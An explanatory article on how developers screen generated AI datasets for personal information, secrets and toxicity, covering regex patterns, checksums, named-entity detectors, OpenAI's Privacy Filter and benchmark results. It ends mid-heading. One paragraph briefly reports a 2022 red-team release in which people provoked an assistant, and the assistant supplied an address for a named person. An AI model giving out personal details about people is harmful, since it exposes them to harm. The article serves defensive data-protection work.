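# Automated screening of generated AI datasets for personal information and toxicity, and what it misses

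## Generated datasets and the checks made before release

A generated dataset, also called a synthetic dataset, is a collection of texts that a language model wrote wholly or in part. Developers use these datasets to train and test other models, often because human-written text costs too much or because the real text, such as medical notes, is too private to share. Before publishing a generated dataset, developers usually screen it with software. Pattern rules and trained detectors look for personal information, and classifiers score each text for abuse and hate. The developers then delete, mask, rewrite or regenerate what the software flags.

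Published generated datasets include instruction data, dialogues and whole documents. Instruction data pair requests with answers, and developers use them to teach a model to respond helpfully after it has learned from bulk text. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses such data for helpful answers and for summaries. *DialogPII* (2026) offers transcripts of invented conversations in several languages, with personal information labelled so that detectors can learn from it. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes GigaVerbo-v2 Synth, a Portuguese collection of documents that models generated from existing seed datasets. A seed document is a real text given to the model as material or as an example. The collection has 11.2 million samples and about 9.3 billion tokens (word fragments). Checking is automatic because of this size, since a person who spent ten seconds on each sample would need about 31,000 hours.

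### How unwanted content gets in

The most obvious way for personal information to get into generated text is through the seed document. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 5,000 simulated patient records. One instruction asked for a paraphrase that preserved every medical fact. In the worked example, the paraphrase turns a list of fields into sentences but keeps the patient's full name, date of birth and street address. Another instruction asked the model to replace any detail rare or distinctive enough to help identify the patient, and to leave common clinical information alone. That version changes the name, birth date and address and replaces an unusual drug with a known one, but keeps the high blood pressure and tooth decay.

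A generated example's link to a real person can matter even when it is looser than a paraphrase. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests companion chatbots with 500 pairs of Chinese and English examples, each with a persona, an event and an opening message. For 417 of the pairs, the team extracted a profile from a real conversation, a different one for each pair, before a model rewrote it and people reviewed it. The team writes in its datasheet that the privacy properties of this portion "come from that pipeline, not from having been generated." The other 83 pairs are not based on real conversations.

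A model can also supply personal information that no seed contained, because it memorised some of its training text. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) first searched C4, a filtered web corpus that many developers train on, and found birthdays at a rate of 0.07%, email addresses at 0.04% and home addresses at 0.03%. They then asked the model Llama 3.2 for the same three items about 28 public figures, telling it not to search the internet. It returned a precise birthday every time, an email address in 58% of cases and a home address in 54%. The team describes the email and home addresses as consistent, which does not mean they were correct. The experiment is good evidence that a model can output personal data, but poor evidence of how often such data ends up in a generated dataset, because the people were famous and the questions asked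 for the information outright. A prompt to write a customer complaint, for example, would not ask for it.

*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports that a detector found personal information in 0.5% to 1.2% of synthetic samples generated from private seeds, or 5,000 to 12,000 per million. The paper does not assume that every hit is a leak from the private data, since a model can make up a name and a phone number. An invented detail can still match a real person by chance. The rate also excludes any personal information the detector missed.

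Finally, some authors generate harmful text on purpose, because a safety classifier has to learn from unsafe examples. Most commercial models refuse to write them. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes such a classifier. Its developers generated the examples with the open model Mixtral-8x7B and their own uncensored models, then used a language-model judge and keyword checks to remove records in which the generator had refused or answered safely. Whether a flagged sample is a fault depends on the dataset's purpose. An ordinary toxicity filter would delete most of what makes this dataset useful, much as a masking rule would ruin *DialogPII*.

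### What the filters look for, and how to count their errors

Personally identifiable information (PII) is data that identifies a person, alone or together with other data. A direct identifier, such as an email address or a national ID number, identifies one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as age, occupation or town, does so only in combination with other data. For example, a small town may have only one 61-year-old vet.

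Liu and colleagues remove phone numbers and email addresses entirely but replace other personal details. Names become roles, such as "the user's mother". An exact age becomes an age band, a town becomes another of similar size and standing, and a date becomes a relative one, such as "three days ago". A rule that searches for email addresses would leave the ages, towns and dates unchanged.

In this literature, toxicity means abusive or hateful content. A classifier gives each text a toxicity score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the classifier flags fewer texts and misses more of the toxic ones.

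Any such filter makes two sorts of error. A false negative, or miss, is an item that it should have flagged and did not. A false positive is a harmless item that it flagged. Take an invented dataset of 10,000 samples, of which 200 contain PII:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains PII | 160 | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Contains no PII | 90 (false positives) | 9,710 | 9,800 |
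| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad samples that the filter flags, here 160 / 200 = 80%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are actually bad, here 160 / 250 = 64%. Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter when bad samples are rare. This filter classifies 98.7% of samples correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

The dataset's developers see only the bottom row of this table, which shows 250 samples flagged and 9,750 passed. They can measure precision by reading the 250, but to measure recall they have to find the 40 that the software missed among the 9,750 it passed. Recall matters most for privacy and is also harder to measure. Liu and colleagues reviewed all 1,000 of their released examples by hand and found no remaining PII, but they still "claim no quantitative recall metric".

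### One sample from seed to release

No standard sets the order of the checks, but a common principle is to run those that need the least computation first. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, an open-source library that can be used to turn a text such as a customer's letter of complaint into a question and answer for training. It can screen the letter before any model processes it.

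1. **Credentials.** The library looks for passwords, access keys and other secrets, and rejects the whole letter if it finds one. Its developers chose rejection over masking because the text around a deleted key would still show a model what exposed credentials look like.
2. **Personal information.** A detector finds names, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and several kinds of account number, and the library swaps each for a realistic fake. A name that occurs three times in the letter gets the same fake all three times. The default list leaves out dates and places, which a preset for clinical and legal text adds.
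3. **Toxicity.** A classifier accepts low-scoring letters and rejects high-scoring ones. A language model can judge those in between, which costs more per letter.

The generator then writes the question and answer from the seed text. Screening the seed first saves money by avoiding paying for generation from text that would fail. But this check cannot catch what the generator adds from its training data, so the output needs its own screening.

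Generated text usually goes through several other filters before it is screened for personal information or toxicity. *Human or Synthetic?* reports a typical set, which strips stock openings from answers, discards texts of extreme length, and drops any document containing a five-token sequence that appears in more than 5% of the generated documents or more than twice within that document. With some further cleaning, these steps remove roughly half of the raw generations. *Tucano 2 Cool* also checks for overlaps with benchmark tests and discards samples with characters from outside the Portuguese alphabet. None of these filters looks for personal information or toxicity, but they affect how much of either remains, so a rate of personal information measured on raw output may not hold for the released dataset.

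The PII rules, trained detectors and toxicity classifier screen the remaining samples, and the dataset's author decides what to do with each one they flag. People then read the whole dataset if it is small enough, or only a selection if it has millions of samples. In *DialogPII*, at least one annotator reviewed each conversation. The problem was often repetition rather than personal information or toxicity. In early rounds, the model kept reusing the same names, places and institutions, and the annotators had to vary them by hand.

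In the last stage, export, CuratorKIT writes a summary of how many samples passed each stage and a separate file of rejected samples with the reason for each rejection. The rejection file is valuable for auditing the filters, but it needs better protection than the dataset itself because it gathers the worst material in one place.

After these steps, the complaint letter has a fake name and email address. If it said that the writer is the only vet in a named town, the default settings give no reason to expect that the town or the job was changed.

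### What the conferences ask

Authors have their own reasons to run these checks. Publishing someone's address in a dataset can expose that person to harm, and a model trained on the dataset may memorise the address and repeat it. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, gives this second reason for masking identifiers in training data. Scientific conferences also add some pressure, though they ask for less than one might expect.

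ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, asks authors in question B4 of its checklist whether they discussed how they checked their data for offensive content and for anything that "names or uniquely identifies individual people", and what they did to protect or anonymise it. In its guidance, it also asks how they checked, for example "with a script, manually on a sample, etc." Authors may answer "No" with a justification, and a "No" is not a ground for rejection. Completed checklists are now published alongside accepted papers, beginning with EMNLP 2025, under a rule announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

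The machine-learning conference NeurIPS similarly used to ask authors, in question 4(e) of its 2022 checklist, whether they had discussed if their data "contains personally identifiable information or offensive content". Its sixteen questions for 2026 no longer include this one. The nearest ones concern safeguards for data with a high risk of misuse and conformity with the conference's code of ethics. Under that code, datasets should minimise the exposure of PII unless the people concerned have consented.

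Papers that present a dataset face stricter rules. In May 2026 the chairs of the datasets track made a machine-readable description of each dataset's risks compulsory in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026). NeurIPS lists eight fields and may reject papers that leave them empty. Authors must declare any synthetic data, point to the seeds, record the filtering steps and describe personal or sensitive information. The examples of sensitive information are mostly attributes such as age, health and religion, whereas the older question brought emails and ID numbers to mind. No field is specifically about offensive content. However, NeurIPS's form, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, includes a prompt for authors to describe their privacy measures and "what residual risk, if any, remains". That is the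 right question, but neither conference asks for a recall figure to answer it.

A completed checklist can be weak evidence that a dataset was screened. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to reason, lists the full standard set of checks for personal and offensive content: regular expressions for emails and phone numbers, a trained detector for names and places, manual spot checks, and toxicity classifiers with "conservative thresholds". But the answer still has a bracketed prompt to specify the tool and version where the classifier's name should be, and it gives no counts. The team may well have run every check, but readers can't tell from this answer.

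### Why a miss travels

Later users of a dataset often treat the publisher's screening as final. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, states this practice most clearly. The company replaces email addresses and numeric identifiers such as phone numbers with placeholders in the text it collected itself. It uses public datasets as distributed because, it says, "their publishers already apply their own PII handling".

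In the first stage of training, SK Telecom trained the model on 3.68 trillion distinct tokens from English web sources, the largest of which was the public corpus Nemotron-CC v2.1, and 1.12 trillion from its own crawl of the Korean web. If all the English sources are public, SK Telecom left more than three-quarters of this web text unmasked.

Scanning trillions of tokens of public data a second time is expensive and produces more false positives, but skipping that scan is justified only if "PII handling" means roughly the same thing everywhere, and it does not. *Apertus* lists email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers for masking, but not phone numbers. If a publisher applied those rules to a generated dataset that contained a real person's phone number, the number would stay in. SK Telecom's rules cover phone numbers, but the company never runs them on public data,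 so the number would reach the model even though both organisations' PII procedures had worked as designed.

The *Apertus* team removes the 5% of documents with the highest predicted toxicity scores in each language. If 8% of a language's documents are toxic, some toxic documents must remain, and if only 1% are, most of the removed documents were harmless. A later user who reads only that the data was filtered for toxicity cannot tell which happened.

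## Pattern matching for emails, phone numbers, URLs and other identifiers

Most of the PII rules that dataset publishers describe are regular expressions, or regexes. A regex describes the shape of a string, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits, and software reports every stretch of text that matches. Regexes need no training data, give the same result every time and run fast enough for trillions of tokens. But they test only shape, so they can flag an order number as a phone number, and they are poorly suited to finding people's names, which have no fixed shape.

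### An email pattern, symbol by symbol

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) gives a short pattern for email addresses:

```
[A-Za-z0-9._%+\-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.\-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,5}
```

- `[A-Za-z0-9._%+\-]+` matches the part before the @ sign. The square brackets list the characters allowed: unaccented letters, digits and five signs. The plus sign after the brackets means "one or more of these". Inside brackets a hyphen normally marks a range, such as A to Z, so the backslash shows that this one is an ordinary hyphen.
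- `@` matches itself.
- `[A-Za-z0-9.\-]+` matches the domain name, such as "example".
- `\.` matches a full stop. Without the backslash, a full stop would stand for any character.
- `[A-Za-z]{2,5}` matches two to five letters, such as "org".

In "Write to maria.lopez@example.org today", the pattern matches only the address. It misses "maria dot lopez at example dot org", a spelling that people use to hide addresses from software like this. It matches only part of `maria@example.photography` because it stops after five letters of the ending, so masking the match leaves "graphy" in the text. It also matches `git@example.org`, which has the form of a shared login on a code server and may not be anyone's mailbox.

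Small differences between patterns can change which addresses they find. *mOSCAR* (2024), which presents a multilingual corpus of text and images, gives an email pattern that starts with `^` and ends with `$`. These symbols require the whole string to match, so the pattern finds nothing in the sentence above unless the software first splits it into words. The pattern also allows only one full stop after the @ sign, so it misses `maria@example.co.uk`.

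### A US phone pattern

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, published a US phone pattern that looks like this in slightly simplified form:

```
\s\(?\d{3}\)?[-. ]*\d{3}[-. ]?\d{4}(?!\d)
```

The first symbol, `\s`, matches a space or line break. A question mark makes the item before it optional, so `\(?` matches an opening parenthesis if there is one. `\d{3}` matches the three digits of the area code, and `\)?` matches an optional closing parenthesis. `[-. ]*` allows any number of hyphens, full stops and spaces, including none. Three more digits follow, then at most one separator, then four digits. The last item, `(?!\d)`, prevents the pattern from matching the first ten digits of a longer number.

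| Made-up text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `Call (214) 555-0142 after six` | Match | Correct |
| `Call +1-214-555-0142` | Miss | No space directly before the area code |
| `Call +44 20 7946 0958` | Miss | British numbers have different groups of digits |
| `two one four, five five five, oh one four two` | Miss | No digits |
| `Order 2145550142 has shipped` | False positive | Ten digits after a space |

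The opening `\s` is also a problem in languages such as Chinese, which do not put spaces between words. The email pattern in *SantaCoder* (2023), a report on a code-writing model, avoids this by accepting a Chinese character as the boundary before an address.

A broader pattern finds more foreign phone numbers but also matches strings that aren't phone numbers. Given one string at a time, the phone pattern in *mOSCAR* matches the British number in the table, but also the date 2024-01-15. Its passport pattern accepts any run of 6 to 15 capital letters and digits, including "WARNING" and "COVID19". *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* instead requires a plus sign and a country code in phone numbers, which removes many false positives but misses every number written in domestic format.

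### Why URLs are harder

A basic URL pattern is shorter than either of these:

```
https?://[^\s<>")]+
```

The URL pattern matches "http://" or "https://" followed by any run of characters other than spaces, angle brackets, double quotation marks and closing parentheses. It finds `https://social.example/maria-lopez`, which could be a personal profile, but misses the same address without the "https://". It also finds the citation `https://journal.example/article/118`.

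URLs are easy to find, but the few that lead to a particular person are hard to distinguish from the majority, which are references, because both have the same format. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues replace all URLs with a generic value in *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of 154.6 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. This hides links to personal profiles but also removes citations, which would be a serious loss in a dataset meant to teach a model to cite its sources.

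A narrower rule matches only links to listed sites where people have profiles. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, match LinkedIn profile links and any link to the code-sharing site GitHub. This skips most citations, but it also matches GitHub pages about software projects and misses profiles on every other site.

Some links expose personal data without naming anyone. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) studies links that companies send to customers by text message. To find those that exposed personal data, the researchers had a language model examine the web pages and the data behind them, and experts then checked what it flagged. Pattern matching on the link alone cannot detect this kind of exposure. A generated dataset is most likely to contain such links if its seed documents did, for example because they were real customer messages.

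### Context words and checksums

Developers can reduce false positives by looking at the words around a match. Subramani and colleagues discard a phone number if the 20 characters before it contain any of 22 words or signs, including "isbn", "serial", "tracking" and "case". They also check that the area code exists and ignore a list of well-known numbers, such as 2147483647, which is the largest whole number that many programs can store and starts with the Dallas area code, 214.

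Context rules also cause errors. This check would not filter out the order number in the table above, because "order" is not on the list, but it would filter out the real phone number in "Just in case: 214-555-0142" because "case" is.

The team tested its patterns on the Pile, a 383-billion-token training corpus, and compared them with an older set from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten corpora. They read 250 matches for each type of identifier from each set. The older phone pattern was almost always wrong. For the new patterns, the team estimated how many of all the matches in the Pile were real:

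| | Matches | Estimated real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Even with these checks, nearly four in five matches for an ordinary US phone number were something else. The team did not measure recall because that would have required many people to read whole documents, exposing the personal information in them.

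Some identifiers have a built-in test. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the others through the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, the algorithm doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. If the last digit is 2 instead, the total is 31 and the number fails. Exactly one last digit works for any given first fifteen, so the test removes about 90% of random sixteen-digit strings.

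International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter test, which only about one random string in 97 would pass. A screening program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from A = 10 to Z = 35, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. A common example, GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, becomes 3214282912345698765432161182, which passes.

US social security numbers have no check digit. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding PII, to scan 2.66 million text fields from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. With some extra patterns, Presidio found 541 supposed social security numbers but only two payment cards and two IBANs. The checksums in card numbers and IBANs probably explain part of this gap, and many of the 541 may be ordinary nine-digit numbers.

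A filter that validates checksums misses an identifier if one digit is wrong. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested regexes with checksums on 1,000 synthetic documents in Russian and 1,000 in UK English, including contracts and medical discharge summaries. The regexes found about 91% of the structured identifiers, such as bank card and health service numbers, and everything they flagged was personal data. They found none of the names, addresses or organisations, so every document still contained details that needed to be hidden.

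Noise added by Beskorovainyi's generator probably explains the missing 9%. The generator made about 40% of the documents noisy, and in those it wrote 30% of the identifiers in words, with dots between the digits, or with a typo that broke the checksum. That is about 12% of all identifiers, more than enough to account for the misses. An account number with one wrong digit can still help someone find its owner. A developer who cares more about recall than precision could therefore use the checksum to rank matches for review instead of discarding those that fail.

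### Passwords and keys

Some passwords and access keys have a recognisable format. *The Moltbook Files* includes a pattern for keys that start with "sk-" followed by 20 to 100 letters, digits, hyphens or underscores, which found 48. Another pattern captures whatever follows "password", "passwd" or "pwd", and found 140. A third matches 12 or more consecutive words from a standard English list, because people can recover a cryptocurrency wallet with such a phrase. It found seven. These counts are low for 2.66 million fields, but the first pattern misses keys with any other prefix.

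For keys without a known prefix, scanners can test how random a string looks, usually by calculating its Shannon entropy. This is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over each distinct character, where *p* is that character's share of the string. The string `passwordpassword` has an entropy of 2.75 bits per character. The string `q7Zt9LmX2vKd4RbW` has sixteen different characters and an entropy of 4 bits per character, the highest possible for its length. A scanner flags unbroken strings whose entropy is above a chosen threshold.

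Entropy tests work better for keys that a machine generated than for passwords that people chose. `Summer2026!` has an entropy of only 3.1 bits per character, so a threshold that catches random keys may miss it. Entropy tests also flag harmless strings, such as the hashes programmers use to check that a file has not changed. The rules in GitLab's *Redact PII during data preprocessing* therefore combine the open-source scanner detect-secrets with a check that the string looks like gibberish, and they leave a hash alone if "hash" or "md5" appears nearby.

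A string can pass all these tests and still be a made-up example or a key that its owner cancelled years ago. The only way to know whether a credential is live is to try it. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how the security company Truffle Security tried the credentials it found in every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets. The company tested keys to Amazon's cloud service with a request that identifies the account behind the key, and 3,343 keys passed. It also tested whether database logins still worked, and 6,121 of 6,802 MongoDB logins did. It then estimated the possible damage from metadata, such as the size of a database, without reading the contents.

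Truffle Security reports finding 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets. The company sells software that finds exposed credentials, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but a count of working logins is much harder to inflate than a count of matches. The risk varies widely between credentials. Many of the exposed databases had names like "test", and the median MongoDB database held 2.8 megabytes. But 318 tokens for Docker Hub, a site where developers share ready-to-run software, would let a stranger upload new versions of that software.

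The scan covered all public datasets, not only generated ones, but one of its cases shows how seed documents can contain secrets. Someone pasted code containing a live Amazon key, belonging to a Brazilian lending company, into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies ended up in other datasets. Developers who use those conversations as seeds also take in the key.

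Few dataset developers should copy the live test, because trying a stranger's password means logging in to that person's account. They also don't need the test if they remove every likely credential, though this discards some harmless strings.

### What the released corpora match

The *Apertus* developers do not apply their masking rules to mathematical data and code because too many harmless strings fit the patterns. This is understandable for mathematics but riskier for code, since programmers often put their email addresses at the top of a file.

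The *Apertus* filters run on DataTrove, an open-source library for processing large text collections. *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a corpus for minority languages, describes DataTrove's PII step at the time, which replaced email addresses and public IP addresses. The *GlotCC* team left phone numbers in place because regexes produced too many false positives. An invented IP address may belong to someone, so the team used six replacement addresses that did not respond when it built the corpus.

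*Dolma* (2024), which describes a three-trillion-token English corpus, uses patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The developers mask the matches in documents that have five or fewer and delete documents that have six or more, reasoning that a page full of contact details probably contains other personal information. In the web portion, 0.02% of documents had matches masked and 0.001% were deleted.

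According to Subramani and colleagues, *Dolma* used the older patterns from *What's In My Big Data?*, whose phone rule was almost always wrong on the Pile. If that rule did no better on *Dolma*, most of the phone placeholders in that corpus replaced text that was not a phone number. Later documentation for the Dolma toolkit lists more options, including a detector based on Presidio and one for passwords and keys based on detect-secrets. Developers have to select these options, so readers who know only that a dataset went through the toolkit can't tell which ones ran.

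Gienapp and colleagues combine regexes with Presidio and screen for more types of contact and payment data than the teams behind the other corpora. They are also the most candid about the result, describing their changes as "surface-level" and the protection as limited. They add that most of their text is historical, which lowers the risk from any personal data that remains.

| | Email | Phone | IP address | Payment card | IBAN | URL | Other |
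|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Apertus* | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | |
| *GlotCC*, with DataTrove | Yes | No | Public only | No | No | No | |
| *Dolma* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | |
| *mOSCAR* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Passport numbers |
| Gienapp and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| *The Moltbook Files* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | US social security and tax numbers, wallet addresses, passwords, keys |

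An earlier case is closer to today's generated datasets because a model wrote half of each conversation. In 2022 Anthropic released transcripts in which people tried to provoke an AI assistant into harmful answers, including giving out personal information. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that Anthropic used a regex to find conversations with personal information, read a sample of the matches to check its accuracy, and removed all the matches before release. Some of the information was fictional. In one conversation the assistant gave a nonexistent address for a named person, and Anthropic still blacked out the name and street when it printed the conversation in the paper.

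### The names that patterns miss

None of the lists in the table includes people's names. Yashwant and colleagues, who work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, measured the effect of this omission. They generated 100 short resumes with nine scored items in each: the subject's first name, last name, email address, phone number, street address, postcode and date of birth, and the name and phone number of one reference. Their regex system caught 800 of the 900 items, missing all 100 of the references' names.

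The system found the other names because each resume came with a line that named its subject, and the software searched the text for that name. This makes sense in a company that already knows whose resume it is processing, but it isn't pattern matching. Without that line, the system would also have missed the 100 first names and 100 last names, and would have caught about 600 of 900, or 67%.

Developers of generated data can sometimes use the same method. If the prompt tells the model to write about Maria Lopez, they can search the output for her name, but that search will miss the name of a doctor or neighbour whom the model adds on its own.

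Even 67% probably overstates how much the patterns would catch in other text. All 100 resumes followed one template, so the patterns caught either every item of a given type or none, which makes the test closer to nine independent results than 900. The pattern for dates of birth works only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", and the template always supplied that label. The pattern would miss the date in a generated conversation where someone says, "I was born on 17 April 1991."

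When the team added a trained model that labels names, the system caught all 900 items. The researchers expect it to miss some in real text, which is longer and messier. The fastest version took 13.5 milliseconds per resume, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for regexes alone. Subramani and colleagues consider such models too slow for a training corpus the size of the Pile, but most generated datasets are far smaller. The 11.2 million texts in GigaVerbo-v2 Synth, a Portuguese collection, are about six times as long as these resumes. If processing time grows in proportion to length, screening them all for names would take roughly 270 hours on one processor core, or a little over four hours on a server with 64 cores.

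## Statistical and language-model detectors of personal information

Names, home addresses and workplaces have no fixed format, so a detector has to recognise them from the words themselves and the surrounding text. Developers train these detectors on texts with the personal details already marked. Most are small models that label every word. Developers can also ask a general language model to list the personal details in a text.

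### How a model finds a name

Named-entity recognition (NER) finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text and labels each with its type. A typical NER model splits the text into tokens and gives each token a probability for every label. In the traditional scheme, B marks the beginning of a name, I a token inside it and O a token outside any name. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Hi, I'm John Doe", in which "John" gets the label B-PER, for the beginning of a person's name, "Doe" gets I-PER, and the other words get O. Software then joins "John" and "Doe" into one span and records where it starts and ends, so that another program can mask it.

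Many newer detectors add E for the end of a name and S for a name of a single token. The extra labels help software correct inconsistent predictions. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for a Dutch name:

| | Anna | van | Dijk |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (begins a name) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| I (inside a name) | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| E (ends a name) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| S (whole name) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
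| O (not a name) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If the software takes the most probable label for each token, it gets B, O, E, which marks the start and end of a name but leaves out the middle. A Viterbi decoder, a standard algorithm for this problem, compares whole sequences and allows only consistent ones. It chooses B, I, E, with a probability of 0.90 × 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.324. The next best sequence, which treats "Anna" and "Dijk" as two separate names, has a probability of 0.006.

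### Presidio and GLiNER

Presidio runs regexes alongside a NER model, which by default comes from spaCy, an open-source library for processing language. Each rule or model returns a span, a type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A pattern that also matches a lot of harmless text starts with a low score, which Presidio raises if a checksum passes or a word such as "passport" appears nearby. The developer sets the minimum score that counts as a detection. Whoever writes a rule picks its starting score, so the scores are not measured probabilities, and a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such matches are real.

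Presidio usually detects names only as well as the NER model inside it. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured identical recall for names with spaCy alone and with Presidio.

Most NER models can use only the labels they learned in training. GLiNER, another open model, takes its labels at run time, as ordinary words. A developer gives it a text and a list of labels such as "person name", "home address" and "school". The model scores how well each short stretch of text fits each label and keeps the pairs that score above a threshold. A developer can therefore add a new type of personal information by adding a label, without retraining the model, though Brynjólfsson and colleagues got the best results with labels that the models' makers had used in training.

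### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model that labels personal information and secrets. It started as a small language model that predicted the next token from the text before it. OpenAI replaced the output layer with one that scores labels, and changed each layer of the model to process a token using the 128 tokens on either side of it. It then trained the model on labelled examples, some synthetic and some from public text that a GPT-5 model had labelled.

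The model has eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, URLs, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark the beginning (B), inside (I) or end (E) of a span, or a single-token span (S). A label for tokens outside any span (O) brings the total to 33. A Viterbi decoder joins the labels into spans. Developers can adjust the decoder to start and continue spans more readily, which raises recall and lowers precision.

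Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it runs on a laptop. Sadani and Kumar found that it takes about one second to process 512 tokens on a computer without a graphics processor (*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, 2026). At that speed, the 9.3 billion tokens of GigaVerbo-v2 Synth would take one such computer about seven months.

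OpenAI meant the model to flag only details that identify a private person and to leave public ones alone. This distinction is hard to make even in a short email. OpenAI's announcement includes an example message about a product launch, and the masked version hides the names, email address and phone number, but also the launch date, which identifies nobody. The model has no categories for health, religion or employment. A sentence about someone's asthma would pass through unchanged unless it also contained a name or another listed item, and then only that item would be masked.

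### Prompting a general language model

A general language model can detect personal information with only a written request. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, asked GPT-4o to return all the PII in a text as a JSON list of exact strings. Software then searched the text for each string to find its position. This extra step is common because language models count characters unreliably, but if the model misquotes a name, the software can't find it.

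An unreadable list is worse, because the software loses every item in the text. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, produced 14 such lists from 560 texts in Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests. Brynjólfsson and colleagues avoided lists by asking large models to edit the document with a file-editing tool, then converting the edits into spans. This worked better than asking for a list directly.

Prompting is attractive mainly because a developer can explain a privacy policy in plain language, including exceptions. The main drawbacks are the cost of a model call for every text and, if the model runs on another company's servers, having to send that company the unfiltered text. Sending the text is a minor concern if the same company's model has just generated it, but a serious one if it is a private seed document.

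### Fifty-one types in 25 languages

Researchers usually compare detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

A filter with 64% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.71. F1 weights precision and recall equally, although a missed home address usually does more harm than a needlessly masked order number.

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built a benchmark of 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages, including medical notes, support tickets and chat logs. The records contain 324,078 marked items of 51 types. The team ran five detectors on 1,000 records, 40 in each language:

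| | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | F1, averaged over types | Recall, high-sensitivity items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.77 |

Presidio found 23% of low-sensitivity items, such as towns and job titles, but only 7% of high-sensitivity items, which include religion, ethnicity, health, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth. Language coverage probably explains part of its poor overall result, since Uppala could pair Presidio with a matching language model in only four languages.

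The other four detectors did best on the high-sensitivity items. Vats and colleagues warn that generated text may state someone's religion or illness more plainly than real text does. This matters less to a developer screening generated text, which may be just as plain. Privacy Filter's 0.57 is harder to interpret. Vats and colleagues attribute much of it to the model's broad labels for accounts and IDs, but their own rules place those numbers in the medium tier. The tiers also seem less reliable than the benchmark's other labels. Two people who checked 510 items agreed almost perfectly with the benchmark on type and position but much less on sensitivity.

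Presidio found 23% of complete mentions of a person, such as "John Smith", but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an ID number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Presidio's weakness here matters because someone who already knows a little about a person can identify them from initials and a few digits.

Presidio's 7% recall on obfuscated mentions is less worrying, because that group includes markers such as "[NAME]" and "REDACTED" as well as names garbled by scanning errors, which a reader could often decipher. Missing a marker lowers a detector's recall but exposes no one. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to ignore placeholders, so it loses recall on this benchmark when it works as intended.

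Privacy Filter's F1 also falls by two-thirds when the spans must match exactly. REDACT marks first and last names separately as well as the full name, whereas Privacy Filter has one label for all of them. Sadani and Kumar also noticed that Privacy Filter's spans sometimes include the space before a name. Neither mismatch would leave a name in the redacted text.

### What people agree is private

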